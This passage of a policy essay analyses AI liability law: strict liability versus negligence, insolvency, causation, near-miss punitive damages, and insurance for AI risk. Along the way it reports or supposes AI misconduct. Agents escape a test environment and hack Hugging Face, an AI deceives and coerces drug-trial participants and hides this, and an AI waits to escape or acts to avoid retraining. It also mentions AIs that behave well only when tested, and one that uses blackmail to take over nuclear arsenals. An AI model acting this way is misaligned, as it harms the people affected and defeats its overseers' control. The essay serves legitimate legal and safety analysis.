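Under strict liability, the injurer bears this whole sum, so the level of care that costs him least also costs society least. A negligence rule leads him to take the same care, as it did with the worn brakes, provided the court sets its standard at that level.

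*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) centers its comparison on how each rule affects the amount of a risky activity people do. Suppose a company rents out an AI agent for $200 a year, which is all the agent is worth to a customer. Even with every reasonable precaution, each agent does an average of $300 of harm to outsiders a year. Under strict liability, the company must pay for that harm, so it loses money on every customer and stops renting. Under negligence, it owes nothing because it has been careful, so it keeps adding customers, and outsiders lose $300 a year for each one. A company can copy software almost for free, so there may soon be a great many agents.

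### When the company cannot pay

Both results assume that the injurer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when he can't, as with the driver who owned only $20,000. If his assets are y, his own costs become

x + p(x) × (y or h, whichever is smaller)

and he takes too little care. He may also take up an activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm.

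Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if the company can lose at most $10 billion, the precaution saves it only $50 million a year in expected damages, and the company will skip it if it considers only its own costs.

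Insurance could help, but the company has little reason to buy enough, so the law would have to require adequate cover. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, and 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. For the AI company with full cover, the share would be 90%.

If the insurer can see the precaution and prices it fairly, the company's premium falls by 0.5% of the amount insured. That discount is worth more than $200 million only if the cover exceeds $40 billion. The threshold drops to $30 billion if the company's own $10 billion remains at risk on top of the policy, because the precaution then also reduces the company's own expected losses by $50 million. The table assumes strict liability and ignores the insurer's overheads and the effect of premiums on the company's wealth.

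| The company's position | Yearly cost if it skips the precaution | Yearly cost if it takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $100 billion | $1,000 million | $700 million |
| Can lose $10 billion, no insurance | $100 million | $250 million |
| Same, plus $20 billion of cover, with a discount for the precaution | $300 million | $350 million |
| Same, plus $40 billion of cover, with a discount for the precaution | $500 million | $450 million |
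| Same, plus $40 billion of cover, with no discount | $500 million | $650 million |

The last row is the most worrying case, because the insurer can't tell whether the company takes the precaution, and even $40 billion of cover leaves the company's choice unchanged. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that cover generally weakens the motive to take care when insurers can't observe it, partly through moral hazard and partly because the premium uses up money the injurer would otherwise have at stake. It may then be better to require companies to hold assets of their own. But requiring either assets or insurance can shut out a small company whose product would do more good than harm, so the best amount to require may be well below the full damage.

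The $10 billion figure is only illustrative. A large AI developer may have a market value many times higher, and fear of losing it could make the company careful. But much of that value is expected future profit, which could disappear after a disaster and leave victims with little to collect.

A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has a stronger reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence it owes nothing if it has taken enough care. Ramakrishnan (2026), of Yale Law School, uses this as an argument against strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's example is a developer worth $5 billion that has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts that chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive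 one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it prevents $800 million more expected harm than the advanced one for an extra $150 million. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, which costs it $60 million including the 1% chance of losing everything. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer chooses that instead, for $50 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, the developer is better off buying the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but on his own figures the incentive is big enough only for the advanced one.

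He also points out that liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer has caused an accident it can't pay for and expects to lose the lawsuit in three years. It has little more to lose, so it may rush out a riskier product, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Proving fault and cause

A victim who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI makes both harder to prove, because its workings are opaque, it adapts, and many companies are involved. The companies hold most of the evidence, and even their engineers often can't explain why a model did what it did.

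A court doesn't always need that explanation. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply the same reasoning to a model's behaviour, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. If a model plainly malfunctioned, the victim could then take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Under a bolder version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

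This would also help with a shortage of expert witnesses. Many of the people best qualified to explain what a developer should have done used to work for one, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many still own shares in their former employer. Independent testers also rely on developers' goodwill for access to the models.

But the inference is weaker when the malfunction is less obvious. A chatbot that gives a patient plausible but wrong advice may have made a mistake that a careful doctor could also make. The patient would then again have to argue about how the developer tested the model.

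Causation remains a problem even when everyone agrees that a model malfunctioned. Courts in ordinary civil cases ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 200 users of a health chatbot would have had a certain complication anyway, and bad advice raises the number to 300. If nothing distinguishes one patient from another, the chance that the chatbot harmed any one of them is one in three. All 300 would lose in court, and the company would pay nothing for the 100 complications it caused. If the advice had raised the number to 500, the chance would be 60%, and the company could end up paying all 500 patients, including the 200 it didn't harm. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to prevent harms that less than double the number of cases, and perhaps too much to prevent larger ones.

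Chatbots leave a written record, unlike the chemicals and medicines that usually raise this problem. A family can often read exactly what a chatbot told a relative before he died, even if they can't prove what he would have done without it.

### Which company pays, and for which losses

When an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Liability was easy to assign in that case because the passenger had dealt only with the airline.

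Tran describes a harder case, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot's advice is wrong, the patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but that company may be too small to pay, and the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Axios lists two more possible defendants, the cloud company that hosts a model and the user who gives it a task. If each party can blame the others, each has less reason to pay for a precaution that mostly reduces someone else's liability. Making the developer primarily liable would make sense for faults in the model itself, but a hospital that ignores the instructions shouldn't be able to pass on the whole cost.

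Some losses may leave the victim with no claim. Negligence law readily covers injuries and damaged property, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. He argues that the developer had no duty under existing negligence law to prevent that loss. He wants courts to recognise such a duty, and cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let the victim of a bank employee's fraud sue the bank for poor supervision.

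In another of his examples, which is closer to the Hugging Face attack, a model repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends a lot of money investigating and securing its systems. Ramakrishnan says tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, offers no redress for this, and that the federal hacking statute might apply only if courts treated the model as capable of breaking the law. If Hugging Face's losses were mostly costs like these, it may have had a weak claim even though everyone knew who was responsible and OpenAI could afford to pay.

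### Losses that nobody sues over

Suppose an AI shopping assistant costs ten million people $3 each by steering them to more expensive products. The total loss is $30 million, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover $3. In the US, one customer can bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected, but many companies' terms of service rule this out. Customers may also not notice the loss, because they never see the cheaper product.

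Distance between the parties also discourages claims. Tran describes how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He had a specific complaint and a known defendant, but he would have faced questions about which country's courts and laws applied, and the claim never went ahead. It is even harder to sue over slow changes to a whole society, such as those in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, because no one can point to a particular loss on a particular day.

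Extinction would leave no victims to bring a lawsuit and no courts to hear it, so in the worked example, a precaution that halved the chance of extinction would save the company nothing in damages. Most managers would still have a strong motive to protect their own lives. But someone who accepts a small personal risk in return for a fortune may impose the same risk on eight billion people who gain much less. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who is generally sceptical of broad liability, accepts in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that liability only weakly deters even much smaller catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. Hanson's proposal to charge extra for near misses is meant to collect some of the money while people are still alive to receive it.

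### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that liability can discourage developers from studying the dangers of their own models. Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it sometimes helps users plan crimes. If a victim later sues, the test results may help prove that the model caused the harm. They also show that the developer knew about the danger, which could lead a jury to add punitive damages. The developer could have avoided creating this evidence by not running the test.

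Makers of chemicals and other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test and report. AI developers face far fewer requirements, and hardly anyone outside these companies can study their newest models. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks liability alone is perverse in some respects, and governments urgently need to require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs.

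In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says these capabilities are emerging. Hanson's case for waiting also depends on how far AI has come, so it needs checking against the same evidence.

One reply is that ignorance is a poor defence, because a court can find a company negligent for failing to run an obvious test. A careful developer can also show its test results to the jury. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. This works best for dangers the industry already knows how to test for, because a jury is unlikely to find a company careless for not running a test that nobody had thought of.

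The objection is also weaker where a fault is cheap to fix. A developer has a reason to look for such faults, because it can correct them and avoid lawsuits. It has much less to gain from discovering a danger that it can't remove without giving up the product, and those are the dangers outsiders most need to hear about.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would be a partial solution at best. The victim wouldn't have to prove what the company knew, but evidence of knowledge would still affect punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could instead penalise companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm. His suggestions include extra damages against a developer that didn't hire independent investigators, and personal liability for its directors after a catastrophe. He doubts that these would be enough.

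Developers sometimes publish bad news about their models. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's report in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and its report in June 2026 that one model had reached that level. The fear of lawsuits didn't stop OpenAI from publishing these findings, but we can't tell from them what developers would have investigated or published without that fear. Lawsuits can also uncover information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week. So liability may discourage research before an accident but still help the public learn about the accident afterwards, though that helps little if the first accident is very large.

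### Should AI makers be strictly liable?

Supporters of strict liability argue that if victims can rarely prove carelessness, companies will pay for too little of the harm they cause. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still prove that the AI caused the harm.

They also rely on Shavell's point about activity. Ramakrishnan reports an argument by the law professor Gabriel Weil that some dangerous behaviour may emerge in ways current science can't predict or prevent. In those cases, a court wouldn't find a precaution the developer had failed to take, so the developer wouldn't be liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether the model was worth releasing at all.

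Ramakrishnan disagrees about the law. Releasing something too dangerous can itself be negligent, as Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 about a drug too harmful for anyone to take. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent, and he thinks a developer who tried this would invite punitive damages. He is probably right about a model that talks a child into suicide. A jury seems less likely to decide that a company should never have released a model that hundreds of millions of people find useful, and he admits that courts sometimes refuse to consider such questions. Even if a jury did decide that, it would be judging whether the model should have been released, not how many copies there should be.

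His main argument against strict liability is that a developer can't charge for some of the benefits its model creates. Suppose a model that finds security flaws is worth $3 billion to the public, because defenders use it to repair their software, and criminals use it to do $800 million of harm. The developer earns $500 million from it. Under strict liability for all the harm, the developer would lose $300 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it, and the public would lose a net benefit of $2.2 billion. Under negligence, a court could decide that releasing it was reasonable. Strict liability can therefore go wrong when outsiders gain a lot, but many AI products mainly benefit the people who pay for them, and a government could subsidise the exceptions.

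Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could make people pay twice for insurance. If an injured patient already has health insurance and the AI company must also insure the same injury, the company's customers pay for the second policy through higher prices. Greater safety might justify the extra cost, but Geistfeld argues that supporters of strict liability have largely ignored it. His objection is weaker for a catastrophe, since few people have enough insurance of their own to cover one.

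American courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI soon. They normally reserve it for activities that are uncommon and that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. As more companies develop powerful models, it will be harder to call that development uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should stop requiring an activity to be uncommon, because a dangerous activity doesn't become safer when more people take it up. If courts accepted his argument, AI would be a good candidate for strict liability. Calo expects courts to refuse to apply it to AI under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

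The two sides differ less than they appear to on the clearest malfunctions, because a developer who had to disprove carelessness would be close to strictly liable. When the harm from an accident exceeds the company's assets, neither rule works well without insurance or safety requirements imposed beforehand.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can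 generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence may be important for AI.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. Companies can't claim under it, and it excludes purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would get nothing from it for an attack like the one in July. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims outside product liability. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside product liability still depend on each country's own law.

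The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm from AI. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. The proposed RISE Act would instead protect developers from many lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published enough information about how their models work.

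States have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because an AI acted autonomously. In California, this settles the question raised by the Air Canada case. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. These reporting laws partly address Ramakrishnan's worry because they require some disclosure before anyone sues.

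Texas has taken a more cautious approach. Its AI law, also in force since January 2026, bans a few harmful uses but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, so victims can't sue under it. The law offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing. This sensibly rewards them for looking for violations, though it doesn't protect them from ordinary lawsuits.

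Most of the prominent lawsuits concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed a Character.AI chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025 and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had been careless or whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

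OpenAI won an early case in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters couldn't show any loss, and partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. The Raine family's suit, filed that August, is more serious. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for its effects on users' mental health. In another suit, filed in December 2025, the estate of a woman killed by her son alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was plotting against him. Suits against OpenAI over deaths and mental distress were still open in August 2026.

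The companies changed their products without waiting for verdicts. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Regulators and politicians were also pressing them, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. Still, the changes are roughly what Hanson expects liability to produce. The victims were identifiable, the chats were on record, and the companies could afford to pay damages.

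## Extra damages for accidents that could have been catastrophes

Ordinary damages do little to deter the largest catastrophes, so Hanson and Weil have each suggested making companies pay more for near misses, which are accidents that did limited harm but whose causes could have produced a catastrophe. A company that expects to pay heavily for a near miss has a reason to remove its causes, which should also make a catastrophe less likely.

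Criminal law does something similar. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil points out that an attacker who tries and fails to kill someone gets a longer sentence than one who only meant to beat them up.

### Hanson's formula

In *Foom Liability*, Hanson begins by noting that many things have to happen before an AI can suddenly overtake everyone and kill them. It has to find a secret way to make huge improvements to itself that are useful for almost everything. Its values have to change drastically, and its owners have to miss this or ignore it until they can no longer stop the AI. He thinks it plausible that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, in which the AI tries to hide its plans and fails, or escapes but can't do much damage.

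Besides strict liability and compulsory insurance, he proposed that the AI's owner should owe damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above 1. Lawmakers would choose M and F. N is the number of these eight danger signs that helped cause the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It was agentic, meaning that it pursued goals by its own actions.
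- It had a wide scope of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property that didn't belong to its owner.

Suppose an accident does $2 million of harm and M is $1 million. The table shows the total damages for three values of F.

| Danger signs that contributed | F = 2 | F = 3 | F = 5 |
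|---|---|---|---|
| One | $6 million | $9 million | $15 million |
| Four | $48 million | $243 million | $1.9 billion |
| Eight | $768 million | $19.7 billion | $1.2 trillion |

M is meant to increase the damages for near misses that hurt hardly anyone. If an AI with all eight signs did only $1,000 of harm before its owner shut it down, and F were set at 3, the damages would be about $6.6 million without M and $6.6 billion with it.

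But M would also produce absurdly large damages for minor harms caused by ordinary software. The agent that allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a fitness class was agentic and could probably do many kinds of task. If those two signs contributed to the harm, somebody would owe at least $9 million. Many AI office assistants now show both signs, so lawmakers would have to drop these signs from the list or limit the formula to certain kinds of accident. Hanson suggested the formula only for "certain AI-mediated harms".

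He offered the formula as a compromise, meant to help a lot if foom was likely and cost little if it wasn't, so that people who disagreed about the risk could accept the same rule and argue only about M and F. This partly works, since companies would pay little if near misses turned out to be rare. But for an accident with all eight signs, raising F from 2 to 5 multiplies the damages by about 1,500. Anyone who thinks foom is absurd will want F close to 1, so disagreement about foom would lead to disagreement about F.

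### Weil's version

Weil wants the extra damages to match the risk a company took. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company would go bankrupt long before paying $10 trillion, an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the release also creates a 1% chance of a smaller accident that the company can pay for. To make the company pay the full $1 billion on average, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because 1% of $100 billion is $1 billion.

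Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that using this AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe causing an average of $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

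That award is too small for Weil's purpose unless the accident was certain to happen. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, the company could have expected to pay just $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. For the expected payment to match the risk, the award would have to be $20 billion.

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) can produce the right figure:

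S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages. N, which is unrelated to Hanson's N, is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the company could have expected to cause. With a 10% chance of $10 million in injuries, CT is $1 million. The participants' actual injuries are ten times that, so their punitive damages add up to 10 × $2 billion, or $20 billion. However, Weil then writes that estimating CT only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done. That would make CT $10 million and reduce the total award to $2 billion. Courts would need the harm expected beforehand, which is harder to estimate.

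The last part of the formula measures how much precautions against an injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average for all the injuries. Someone whom an AI tricked into a drug trial would therefore probably get more in damages than someone hurt by the AI's arithmetic mistake.

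Weil told AXRP that Hanson had wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds that formula arbitrary because it gives every sign equal weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. He has a point. When OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, it isn't clear whether they were fighting their owner for control or just looking for information about a score. With F at 3, deciding that they were fighting for control would triple the bill. But a jury could at least hear evidence about what those agents did, while Weil's formula would also require it to estimate how likely they were to do something far worse. He said he would welcome a formula with inputs that were easier to estimate, but didn't think anyone was ready to write one.

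### What American law would have to change

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, but Hanson's and Weil's proposals could impose them on a company that had taken reasonable care. Weil also writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised.

The closest case may be *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the company's scheme could have cost its target far more. But the company had acted in bad faith, and the court has since become stricter. In 2003 it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people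 outside the case. The award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times the compensation, and nearly all of it is for endangering people outside the case.

In almost every state, wrongful death law lets survivors sue for their own losses, but not for what the dead person lost. Weil observes that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doesn't expect courts to be that literal, but he wants states to allow damages to include the value of the life to the person who died.

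Courts could drop the malice requirement, but Weil doubts that they will, since economists have argued against the requirement for decades without success. Legislators could change the rule before any accident happened and require insurance at the same time, which courts can't do. But legislators rarely make it easier to sue, and Weil admits that laws described as tort reform almost always limit liability. He thinks his proposal might still look moderate to politicians already considering a ban on larger models.

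Lawmakers would also have to decide who gets the money. A person who can collect $20 million for a $100,000 injury has a reason to seek one out. In June 2024 Hanson added a note to *Foom Liability* saying that victims should get "not much more than D" and the rest should go to a more diffuse recipient. D is the total damages, so he presumably meant H, the harm.

### Too few warnings

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his scheme fails if companies can expect a catastrophe to happen without a smaller accident first. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, but only up to ten times as large if there are ten warnings.

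This is closely related to the objection that nobody could pay the award, because the rarer the warnings are, the larger the damages for each one have to be. The $10 trillion catastrophe had a hundred warning accidents for each disaster, so the damages for each warning had to be $100 billion. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion. A company that could pay no more than that would bear only a tenth of the risk. The gap is far larger for extinction. At $10 million a life, the damages for eight billion deaths would be $80,000 trillion, and a company that could pay $10 billion would bear the full risk only if there were eight million warnings for each extinction.

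A company might also get rid of the warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. It could train an AI not to lie to patients without fixing whatever made it willing to lie. Weil's formula is supposed to prevent this by doubling the damages for each warning if warnings become half as likely. That works only while the company can pay. If warnings in the example fell from 1% to 0.1%, the damages for each would have to be $1 trillion, but the company would still lose at most $10 billion. Its expected payment would fall from $100 million to $10 million even though the risk of catastrophe hadn't changed.

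### An AI that waits

Some AIs may cause no small accidents because they are capable enough to wait. Weil describes a system that serves people faithfully until it gets the chance to break free. If he is right that this could happen, near misses would provide the least information about the most dangerous systems.

Hanson expects many near misses because an AI would have to succeed at many things to cause a catastrophe. Suppose it has to hide its plans, escape its owners and overcome resistance, with a 50% chance of success at each step. If the steps are independent, seven attempts in eight fail. But an AI clever enough for one step may well be clever enough for all three, which makes failures rarer. If it can also judge its own chances, it may wait until it is almost sure to succeed.

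Weil replies that waiting has disadvantages. If developers are about to retrain an AI, it might act early despite poor odds to avoid losing its current goals. Another AI might care only about finishing its present task and not mind if people later found out how it did so. These are plausible reasons to expect some failed attempts, but Weil's punitive damages scheme needs a lot of them. Human coup plotters, who also wait for good odds, have failed in public about once for every success, which would be far too few failures for the scheme.

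Yudkowsky was nevertheless fairly positive about Hanson's plan. "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping," he wrote in a comment that *Foom Liability* quotes. Worldwide enforcement is a big condition. Weil expects that strict rules in one country could push AI development into another, and that governments building AI themselves would mostly be immune from lawsuits or care little about them.

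### Accidents that companies hide

Higher damages for near misses also make it more profitable to hide them. Suppose a company discovers an accident with four danger signs that would cost it $243 million under Hanson's formula. If it reports the accident, it pays that sum. If it says nothing and has a 30% chance of being found out, it pays $73 million on average. Reporting would be cheaper only if the total penalty for a discovered cover-up exceeded $810 million. Cruise paid $2 million in penalties for its misleading reports about the dragged pedestrian.

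A company can't know in advance which accidents it will manage to hide, so it still has a reason to prevent them all. Employees who know about a cover-up could also report it, and a government could pay them a share of the damages for doing so. Both arguments are stronger for accidents with outside victims, who may ask questions themselves.

When a company catches its AI preparing to escape and stops it in time, nobody outside the company has been hurt, so nobody can sue, even though such cases could be among the most useful warnings. A government could fine the company instead, but the company may be the only one that knows, and a fine would give it a strong reason to keep quiet. It seems better to require companies to report such cases and save the large penalties for those that don't.

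### Can a jury estimate the risk?

To set Weil's damages, a jury would need to know the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil suggests estimating the risk from each route to catastrophe separately, using one set of tests for how likely the AI is to be capable of following it and another for how likely it would be to do so if it could. If those probabilities are 10% and 0.1%, the risk from that route is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the risks from the known routes gives a minimum, since testers may have missed some routes. If the AI behaved well only because it recognised the tests, this total would be far below the true risk.

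Weil responds to doubts that juries can do this by noting that they already put a price on pain, which is also hard to measure. Regulators must estimate the risk too, and they have to do so before an accident has revealed anything about the system. He also argues that juries' estimates needn't be accurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average.

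That last reply fails when some awards are too big to pay. Suppose the right award is $8 billion and the company can pay at most $10 billion. If half of all juries award $2 billion and the other half award $14 billion, the average award is correct. But the company can pay only $10 billion of the larger award, so it pays $6 billion on average.

Juries might also overestimate the risk, because people tend to think an accident was more predictable than it was. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi argued that this hindsight bias makes juries bad at setting punitive damages, though Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes their evidence. Weil wants jurors to use the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the company released the AI. They could use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise their estimate of how likely those dangers were.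 That would be hard for jurors who had just spent weeks hearing about the accident. Cooter's *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* says that juries need precise instructions to award consistent punitive damages, which is a reason to use something like Hanson's list.

### Charging before the accident

A government could instead charge companies beforehand, which would avoid both the jury and the wait for a warning. In the earlier example, a $1 billion fee would cost the company as much on average as a 1% chance of owing $100 billion, and a large developer could pay it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a fee of this kind for each large training run. The government would provide disaster cover in return, and could spend the fees on safety research. Trout also doubts that Weil's damages would make companies more careful, because companies might consider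 spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety.

The fee is hard to set. Weil supports taxes on carbon, since a ton does much the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. A developer would have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting the developer's fee. Even if everyone answered honestly, they could all be wrong, and Trout admits that the method needs more testing.

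The blogger Peter McCluskey proposed a simpler variant of Hanson's plan. He would require the most ambitious AI developers worldwide to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. His example of a near miss is an AI that uses hacking and blackmail to gain apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before people shut it down, without clear harm to anyone innocent. He guesses that the penalty should be $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten.

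McCluskey worries most about developers who are overconfident about safety but still care about money. Such a developer might see no danger in a system that its insurer thinks has a 5% chance of starting a minor war. The insurer would charge for that risk, and the developer might then take precautions that also made extinction less likely. *Efficient liability law* gives some theoretical support for this approach. It finds that when injurers think harm is less likely than their victims do, the best rule is strict liability with damages above full compensation.

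He thought this might achieve little. Because no company could pay for the worst accidents, he guessed that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. Even with an international agreement, he saw a 55% chance that developers would find ways around the insurance requirement. He gave only a 10% chance to the result he hoped for, in which the requirement delayed advanced AI by a year or two and led to more safety research. In that case, insurers would at first want more than $10 billion to cover even the most reputable developers, and would later sell policies for $3 billion. Overall, he saw a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, which he still considered a lot given the stakes.

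## Which AI losses insurers can cover

The largest reported policy for AI risks covers about $300 million, while McCluskey's plan would start at $10 billion. Hanson's compulsory insurance would also depend on insurers covering far larger AI losses than they do now.

### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects a small payment, or premium, from every customer and pays the few who have a loss. This works best when the insurer has many customers whose losses are independent of one another, when it can estimate those losses, when there is a limit to how much it could lose in the worst year, and when customers can afford the premium.

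Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI accident that costs $1 million. Their insurer pays out $10 million a year on average. If the accidents are independent, it will get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so it is fairly safe with $20 million. But suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and accidents happen only when a fault in that model affects every firm at once. The insurer still pays out $10 million a year on average, but it now pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once every 100 years.

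| | 1,000 independent firms | 1,000 firms that depend on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 |
| Most years | 4 to 16 claims | No claims |
| Money the insurer needs | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly premium per firm | About $10,500 | About $57,000 |

The premiums are based on the assumption that investors want an extra 5% a year on money they might lose, and they leave out the insurer's other costs. Few firms would pay $57,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $10,000. Signing up more customers doesn't help when they all share one model, because the insurer still needs $1 million per firm. If the firms were independent, having 10,000 of them would reduce the amount needed from $20,000 to about $13,000 per firm, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

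Spreading customers over several models would help. If ten models served 100 firms each and failed independently, $200 million would cover the claims unless three or more failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 9,000 years. The premium would fall to about $19,000. But most businesses use models from a handful of developers, and separately built models can share weaknesses.

Solvency rules may not make insurers hold enough money to cover the shared fault. European regulators require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the fault had a 1-in-300 chance of occurring each year, an insurer could meet that standard with hardly any money set aside for it, collect premiums for decades, and then go bankrupt when the fault occurred.

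Insurers can cover some correlated losses. Private insurers covered more than $50 billion in losses from Hurricane Ian in 2022. They had a century of storm records, and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) could spread the loss around the world because a hurricane in Florida does no damage in Japan. Losses from a faulty AI model may be harder to spread this way because they could occur in both places at once.

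AI losses are also hard to estimate. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses ranging from the few hundred dollars Air Canada paid over its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. The report cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that attackers took more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 and about ten hours in 2026.

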